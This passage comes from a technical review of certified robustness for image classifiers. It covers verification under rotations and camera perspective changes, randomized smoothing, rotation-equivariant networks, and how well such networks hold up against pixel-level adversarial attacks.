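Certified training was more clearly successful for steering. Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image and certified them for rotations of up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the proof could only bound the steering angle between −90 and 90 degrees. Certified training narrowed this range to an average width of 5.43 degrees. The average error on unrotated images also fell, from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees, though dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, lowered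 it further to 4.85.

### Tilted cameras

Turning a camera sideways does more than move or rotate the picture, because parts of the scene that become more distant also shrink. In May, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the pixel enclosures to such changes of perspective. If the camera turns sideways by ψ, a pixel u columns from the image centre takes its value from column

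u₀ = f (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels. The formula breaks down where the denominator is zero, but in their tests this happened only at 72 degrees or more. For small turns, u₀ changes at a limited rate, so sampling, fitting lines and correcting them works as before.

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images per dataset with camera turns of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 1 metre. For turns around the viewing direction, which are ordinary image rotations, they certified 61 percent of MNIST digits and 69 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs. For sideways turns, the shares fell to 25 and 7 percent. For the one traffic-sign network they tested, they certified no images under any of the six camera movements.

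That zero is weaker evidence of danger than it appears. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the traffic-sign checks. In the others, it may have found a failure at an image that lies inside the enclosure but that no camera position would produce. Durand and colleagues also checked each range as a single interval, although they recommend splitting wide ranges. Still, the network is known to be fragile under pixel noise, and replacing the black borders with reflected image content did not change the result.

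Certification rates were also low for a network that detects whether a runway is visible. Durand and colleagues certified 16 percent of its test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for turns of 1 degree. They had trained the network on shifted, rotated and distorted copies of images, but without any method designed to make it robust.

The perspective formulas generally assume a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. The exception is a sideways turn exactly about the camera's optical centre, which keeps nearby and distant objects aligned, so the formula holds for any scene.

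### Controllers that act on images

Unlike a classifier's output, a controller's output changes what the camera records next. Estornell, Jung and Everett account for this feedback in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (July 2025). They split the scene into objects that move separately and use DeepG to bound the pixels of each one. In a two-link robot arm, for example, the first link only rotates, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first.

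Their program combines these enclosures into bounds on the whole image and propagates them through the controller to get a range of possible actions. A model of the machine's motion turns those actions into a range of possible next states, and the calculation repeats from those states.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The bounds remained useful for several time steps but widened at each one, most of all for the second link of the arm in another task. Computing bounds for one 100-by-100-pixel image took 4 to 26 seconds. The method requires the true state range, a model of the motion and a scene that divides cleanly into objects. A simulator provides all three, but a real robot would need further guarantees that its camera images match the simulated ones.

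### What the proof assumes

A pixel certificate holds for one stored image and one way of rotating it. A proof for bilinear interpolation doesn't apply if the deployed software uses bicubic. DeepG's correction doesn't work with nearest-neighbour interpolation at all, because the pixel values jump and no finite L bounds how fast they change.

The fill value also affects how many images can be certified. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34 percent of CIFAR-10 images with black borders and 42 percent with borders that repeat the image's edge. Like a TSS certificate, the proof starts from the clean image and covers a single rotation.

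Saving the rotated image rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels. This can change its value by up to 1/510, or about 0.002, which may put it outside a tight enclosure. The verifier can allow for this by moving both lines outwards by that amount.

The verifier must also account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic. For a strict proof, it must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and allow for rounding errors in the deployed network's computations.

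The program also has to implement the mathematics correctly. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues added a missing term to the Lipschitz bound in the PWL code. The error e is the difference between a line and the pixel curve, so it can change as fast as the two slopes combined, but the code had left out the line's slope. If the bound L is too small, the corrected line can lie above the curve at some angles, which invalidates the certificate. Super-DeepG reuses PWL's code for this bound, so anyone who relies on its certificates should check that the term is there.

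## Built-in invariance, smoothing and verification compared and combined

A guarantee built into the architecture holds for every image, but on a square pixel grid it covers only quarter turns, reflections and some shifts. Smoothing and verification can cover every angle in a range, but they must be repeated for each image. The two approaches have different strengths, so it makes sense to combine them.

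### The three methods side by side

| | Built-in invariance | Randomized smoothing | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every image | One image at a time | One image at a time |
| Transformations covered | The network's group, which on pixels means quarter turns and mirror images | A chosen range of angles or sizes | A chosen range of angles, sizes, shifts or camera turns |
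| Exact or statistical | Exact, apart from rounding | Statistical, often with a failure probability of 0.1 percent | Exact, if the verifier allows for rounding |
| Cost of certifying an image | None | Thousands to millions of network runs | From under a millisecond to tens of minutes, depending on the network |
| Interpolation rule | Irrelevant, because a quarter turn needs no interpolation | The error bound depends on it | Every pixel bound depends on it |
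| Received image without the original | Yes | Sometimes, mainly for small images | No |

The last row matters because a deployed system usually has only the image it receives. If that image is an exact quarter turn of some original, an invariant network gives both the same label, and this guarantee doesn't require access to the original. For other rotations, the individual guarantee of Fischer and colleagues can work without the original, but TSS and the published verifiers need it.

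Smoothing and verification also differ in the time and memory they need. As *Position* explains, smoothing needs many runs of the network but little memory, and the runs can proceed in parallel on any number of processors. Verification may need only one pass, but that pass takes so much time and memory that it limits the size of the network. The paper also notes that direct comparisons of these requirements are rare.

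The methods cannot be ranked by their published accuracies because the tests differ. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, TSS certified 70.6 percent of 500 photographs and Super-DeepG certified 65 percent of 100, using different networks. With 100 photographs, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Other tests use ranges of 30 or 50 degrees, and some exclude images that the network misclassified before rotation.

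### Certifying a quarter of the circle to cover all of it

If a classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns, a certificate for angles from −45 to 45 degrees covers the full circle. This result is derived here rather than taken from a published theorem. It holds because rotating an image by θ and then by a quarter turn gives exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by θ + 90°. Not all rotations combine this way, since two successive 45-degree rotations do not give the same pixels as a quarter turn.

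Let Q be the counterclockwise quarter turn, which takes the value at pixel (u, v) from pixel (v, −u). Applying it after the rotation R_θ gives

(Q R_θ x)(u, v) = (R_θ x)(v, −u) = x̃(v cos θ − u sin θ, −v sin θ − u cos θ).

A single rotation by θ + 90° reads the image at

(u cos(θ + 90°) + v sin(θ + 90°), −u sin(θ + 90°) + v cos(θ + 90°)).

Since cos(θ + 90°) = −sin θ and sin(θ + 90°) = cos θ, this is the same point. Both routes interpolate only once, at the same place, so they return the same value. For the lone bright pixel at (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation followed by a quarter turn puts 0.5858 at (−1, 1) and 0.2071 at both (0, 1) and (−1, 0), as does a single 135-degree rotation.

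Every angle is a multiple of 90 degrees plus some θ between −45 and 45 degrees. For an invariant classifier f,

f(R_(θ+90°k) x) = f(Q^k R_θ x) = f(R_θ x).

If the certificate proves that the label on the right is the same for every θ in the range, then the label is the same at every angle.

The image must be square, and the network must meet the stride condition at its input width. Bilinear interpolation with a symmetric fill, such as black on every side, satisfies the derivation's assumptions. The software must also rotate about the exact centre of the image. The rotation formula printed in the Super-DeepG paper by Cohen and colleagues places the centre half a pixel off along each axis, so a 90-degree rotation also shifts the picture by one pixel and pushes a line of pixels out of the frame. Anyone combining the tool with an invariant network should check which centre the code uses.

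With intervals of 1 degree, a verifier needs 90 checks for a p4 network instead of 360. The time saved may be less than fourfold, because the network computes four maps for each filter, so each check may take longer. Averaging over orientations at the end of the network instead of taking the maximum would help, because an average of linear bounds is also linear and adds no slack.

The required range of rotations is wider than most verification studies have tried. Cohen and colleagues certified digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and photographs for 10 degrees or less. Digits are also unsuitable for a full-circle certificate, because a 6 and its upside-down copy would have to share a label. Tissue and galaxy images would suit it better.

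A p4m network extends the result to mirror images. Rotating a picture by θ and then mirroring it gives the same pixels as mirroring it first and then rotating it by −θ, if the interpolation and fill treat left and right alike. A certificate from −45 to 45 degrees therefore also covers the mirror image at every angle.

The derivation also works with smoothing if the vote preserves the network's invariance. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give conditions for this. Independent, equally strong noise on every pixel preserves invariance to quarter turns, because a quarter turn only reorders the pixels. Random transformations also preserve it if applying them before or after the quarter turn gives the same result. Random rotations do under bilinear interpolation with a symmetric fill.

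TSS has certified digits for rotations of up to 50 degrees. With a p4-invariant network inside the vote, such a certificate would cover every rotation angle. But exact invariance is guaranteed only for the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. A program samples a limited number, so an image and its quarter turn can still receive different labels by chance, most likely when the vote is close.

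### One noise certificate for four orientations

Quarter turns also preserve the distance between images, since they move pixel values without changing them. Suppose an invariant classifier has a noise certificate of radius R around x, and let z be any image within R of the turned image Qx. Turning z back gives an image within R of x, so the classifier gives that image the same label as x. Because the classifier is invariant, z has that label too, so one certificate covers all four orientations of x.

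The image with one bright pixel is 1.41 away from its copy rotated by a quarter turn. A noise certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover the rotated copy, but invariance gives that copy its own protected region of the same radius.

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves that if a classifier is invariant to a group of transformations, a certificate for any set of images extends to the orbit of every image in the set, regardless of how the certificate was obtained.

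Schuchardt and colleagues extended the idea to outputs that should turn with the input, such as a flight path predicted from drone footage. They measure the distance between two inputs after aligning them as well as the group allows:

d̂(x, x′) = min_g d(x, T_g x′).

The predictions are compared after the rotation in the output is undone. It has been proved that an equivariant network is robust in this sense exactly when it is robust to ordinary noise, so existing noise certificates for such networks already cover more inputs than their radius suggests.

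A TSS-style certificate can also cover noise added to a rotated image (again a derivation). TSS shows that every rotated image in its range lies within a distance M of a sampled one, and that noise of size up to R doesn't change the prediction for any sampled image. Noise of size up to R − M therefore doesn't change the prediction for any rotated image in the range. With an exactly invariant network and a range of 45 degrees either way, this holds for every rotation angle.

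Even a small allowance would be useful. Saving a rotated colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels rounds about 150,000 values to the nearest of 256 levels. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, they move the image by about 0.44 in total. That is about two-thirds of a radius of 0.64, so a certificate that barely succeeds for the unrounded rotation may not cover the saved file.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

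An equivariant network's error bound might serve as a certificate for angles between the quarter turns. If the bound limits the change in each class score under a rotation to at most ε, the margin rule certifies every image with a margin above 2ε, without sampling or verification.

The known bounds are not tight enough for a certificate. The bound by Xie and colleagues is far too large, and the bound for a single steerable convolution omits a constant needed to calculate it. *RotDCF* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the features of its rotation-equivariant network are stable when the input varies, under general assumptions on the filters. This is useful theory, but a certificate needs a numerical bound on how much the scores can change.

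A simpler design gives a bound that one can calculate. Suppose a program averages a classifier's scores over N copies of the image, rotated by multiples of 360/N degrees. If the image arrives already rotated by one of these angles, the program rotates it a second time. Each copy then differs from a single rotation by the composition error. If that error is at most E and each score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

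ε = LE.

Fischer and colleagues used E = 0.45 for MNIST digits. If the same value held for all the angles, a margin above 0.9L would certify the label. But a margin that large also gives a noise certificate of radius 0.45, which they already require of their inner classifier, so the average makes the problem no easier. If the original image and the N angles are known, one can just run the network on all N rotated copies and compare the labels.

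Measured equivariance errors cannot serve as ε either, since they are averages or samples. For now, the practical way to obtain ε is to run a verifier on each image.

### Smoothing for rotated points

Schuchardt and Günnemann study shapes stored as lists of points instead of pixels. A flat shape with N points is an N × 2 table X of coordinates. They smooth the classifier by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, which gives the usual radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's probability.

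For a classifier that ignores shifts, the size of a change is measured after subtracting the average movement of the points. If two points on a line move by 5.0 and 5.2, the change has a length of 7.2. Subtracting the average of 5.1 leaves movements of −0.1 and 0.1, with a length of 0.14. For a classifier that ignores rotation, the changed shape is first rotated to match the original as closely as possible, and only the remaining difference is measured.

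They then asked whether the available information allows a stronger certificate. An ordinary smoothing proof assumes the worst classifier consistent with the observed votes. If the real classifier is invariant, the proof only has to consider invariant classifiers. The resulting certificate is strictly stronger for rotations, but for shifts it is no better than the one obtained by subtracting the average.

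The improvement can be large when the noise is much larger than the shape. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a shape whose coordinates have a total length of 0.01, the certified change grew from about 0.4 to 0.73. Real shapes are much larger. The MNIST digits, stored as points, had an average length of 10.67, and the classifier stayed accurate only when the noise was small by comparison.

In the main test, Schuchardt and Günnemann shifted the points by a random perturbation of length 0.1 and rotated the result by up to 10 degrees. With σ = 0.1, the ordinary certificate covered almost no shapes once the rotation reached 2 degrees, because a 2-degree rotation moves a typical digit by 0.37, while even 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only about 0.32. The certificates that used invariance hardly changed with the angle. The stronger version never succeeded where simple alignment had failed, so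 simple alignment is probably good enough in practice.

These results do not carry over directly to photographs. Rotating a list of points multiplies the coordinates by a matrix, which preserves all distances and the distribution of the noise. Two successive rotations also equal one combined rotation exactly. Rotating a pixel image changes the norm of its pixel values, and two successive rotations only approximate the combined one. Rotation also changes the noise, because a value interpolated midway between four noisy pixels is their average and has a quarter of the original noise variance. Only quarter turns and mirror images avoid these problems, because they just reorder the pixels. Schuchardt and Günnemann list invariances of flat images among the cases they do not cover.

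No published test seems to certify a rotation-equivariant classifier of pixel images over a range of angles. Schuchardt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet proved robustness for rotation-equivariant models, and their experiments used point clouds, molecules and graphs. For molecules, their bounds on how much small disturbances could change the predicted forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. The closest image experiment is the 2026 test of an equivariant network that estimates a digit's angle, but its certificate covers pixel noise, not rotation.

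A simple, direct test would be to train an exact p4 network and an ordinary one on tissue images, certify the first from −45 to 45 degrees and the second over the full circle, and compare accuracy and time.

### Does equivariance protect against pixel noise?

In October 2025, Wang, Uddin and colleagues argued that equivariant layers make a network more robust to deliberate pixel changes, even without adversarial training. They used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM changes every pixel once, by up to a chosen amount, in the direction that most increases the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and is usually stronger.

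Their most successful networks replace the first layer with parallel branches, one ordinary and the others equivariant. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network classified 2.5 percent of images correctly under PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.01. Adding a rotation branch raised this to 24.7 percent, and adding a scale branch as well raised it to 29.6 percent. Because the ordinary branch remains, none of these networks is exactly invariant.

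Wang and colleagues also compared a ten-layer network that uses p4 convolutions throughout against an adversarially trained ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under each attack.

| Largest pixel change | FGSM, p4 network | FGSM, adversarial training | PGD, p4 network | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
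| 0.05 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 42.1 |

Although it never trained on attacked images, the p4 network did slightly better against the weaker attack, but it did worse against the stronger one.

Other results are less favourable. On CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, fog and other damage, the ordinary network averaged 7.3 percent accuracy under attack at the smallest pixel change. Adding a rotation branch raised this to 13.6 percent, but rotation and scale branches together lowered it to 3.0 percent. Placing the equivariant layers one after another instead of side by side also gave poor results. The benefit of equivariance seems to depend heavily on the rest of the design.

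The paper's theory does not explain the gain. It shows that the margin changes equally fast at every orientation of an image, but not that it changes slowly. For example, a classifier could multiply an image's average brightness by 1,000, round down and answer according to whether the result is odd or even. This classifier would be exactly invariant to quarter turns, yet a brightness change of 0.001 would flip its answer. The proof also equates the margin's steepest slope in a whole region with its slope at one image, which invariance does not justify.

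Wang and colleagues express their robustness bounds through CLEVER, which samples the margin's slope at random points near the image, estimates the steepest slope from those samples and divides the margin by it to get a robustness radius. If the margin is 2.8 and the estimated slope is 4, the radius is 0.7. But if the slope reaches 14 at a nearby point that wasn't sampled, the same calculation justifies a radius of only 0.2. A CLEVER score is therefore an estimate, not a certificate. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues report accuracy under attack rather than CLEVER scores.

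Earlier tests found no such protection. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked three kinds of rotation-equivariant network with FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The attacks fooled the networks in almost every case. DeepFool's success is weak evidence against protection by itself, because the method has no fixed limit on the size of the change, but FGSM's success conflicts more directly with the 2025 results.

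Dumont and colleagues found protection against small rotations. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled an ordinary network in 77.9 percent of attempts and a network equivariant to quarter turns and reflections in 52.1 percent. The exact symmetry cannot explain the difference, because the range contains no quarter turn. Designing a network for all angles did not guarantee an advantage either. On MNIST, rotation attacks fooled such a network in 4.8 percent of attempts and the ordinary network in 1.2 percent.

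Training a network to be robust to both spatial changes and pixel noise is difficult. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, there is a trade-off between robustness to rotations and shifts and robustness to pixel noise. They also tested equivariant networks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared ways of training for both. Its best combined method did worse than specialised networks in every setting except the one where the attacker combined the two kinds of change.

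An exactly invariant network does not need training on quarter turns, so it may avoid part of that trade-off. But Singla and colleagues' experiments with shift invariance show that built-in invariance can also reduce robustness to noise. The evidence is too mixed to rely on equivariance as a defence against pixel attacks. A noise certificate for the finished network would settle, for each image, whether it resists noise.

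Invariance can also discard too much. Taking the maximum over four orientations gives 3 for feature responses of 3, 1, 0 and 0, but also for 3, 0, 1 and 0, even though no rotation turns one set into the other. An attacker could exploit this by changing an image's meaning while leaving the network's pooled features unchanged.

Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace the maximum with the triple correlation, which multiplies the responses at three orientations and sums the products over all rotations of the triple. The result does not change when the image rotates, but it preserves how the responses are arranged. In their tests, this made networks more resistant to such attacks and more accurate.

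### What certificates leave open to an attacker

*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate does not show that the label is right, so an image that an attacker has already altered to fool the network may itself be certified. Adding invariance only extends that certificate, with its wrong label, to the image's other orientations.

The guarantee also applies only to the kind of change that was certified. *Position* points out that noise certificates are unlikely to cover rotations. Even for pixel changes, the way of measuring distance matters. If an attacker changes each of the 150,000 values in a colour photograph by one brightness level out of 255, the result is about 1.5 from the original, more than twice a certified radius of 0.64, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. Certificates may even help attackers who can read them, by showing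 which changes are not worth trying.

*Position* considers two replies. The first is that any improvement in robustness makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. The paper accepts this but warns that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. The second is that certification is still a tool for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. The paper answers that these users also need a clear account of those limits, and that other people will eventually rely on their systems.

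A guarantee against specific transformations is more useful when the threat is well defined. If a tissue slide can enter a scanner in any of four orientations and the software turns the stored image exactly, a network invariant to those turns gives the same prediction for all four. The guarantee is less useful when an opponent can choose the kind of change. For example, a certificate for rotations up to 30 degrees gives no protection against an opponent who crops the image.

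*Position* suggests that a missing certificate may provide the most dependable information. An image that the program cannot certify may lie close to a decision boundary, so a hospital could send that slide to a pathologist. This rule would also flag some images unnecessarily, because smoothing and verification can both fail to certify stable labels.
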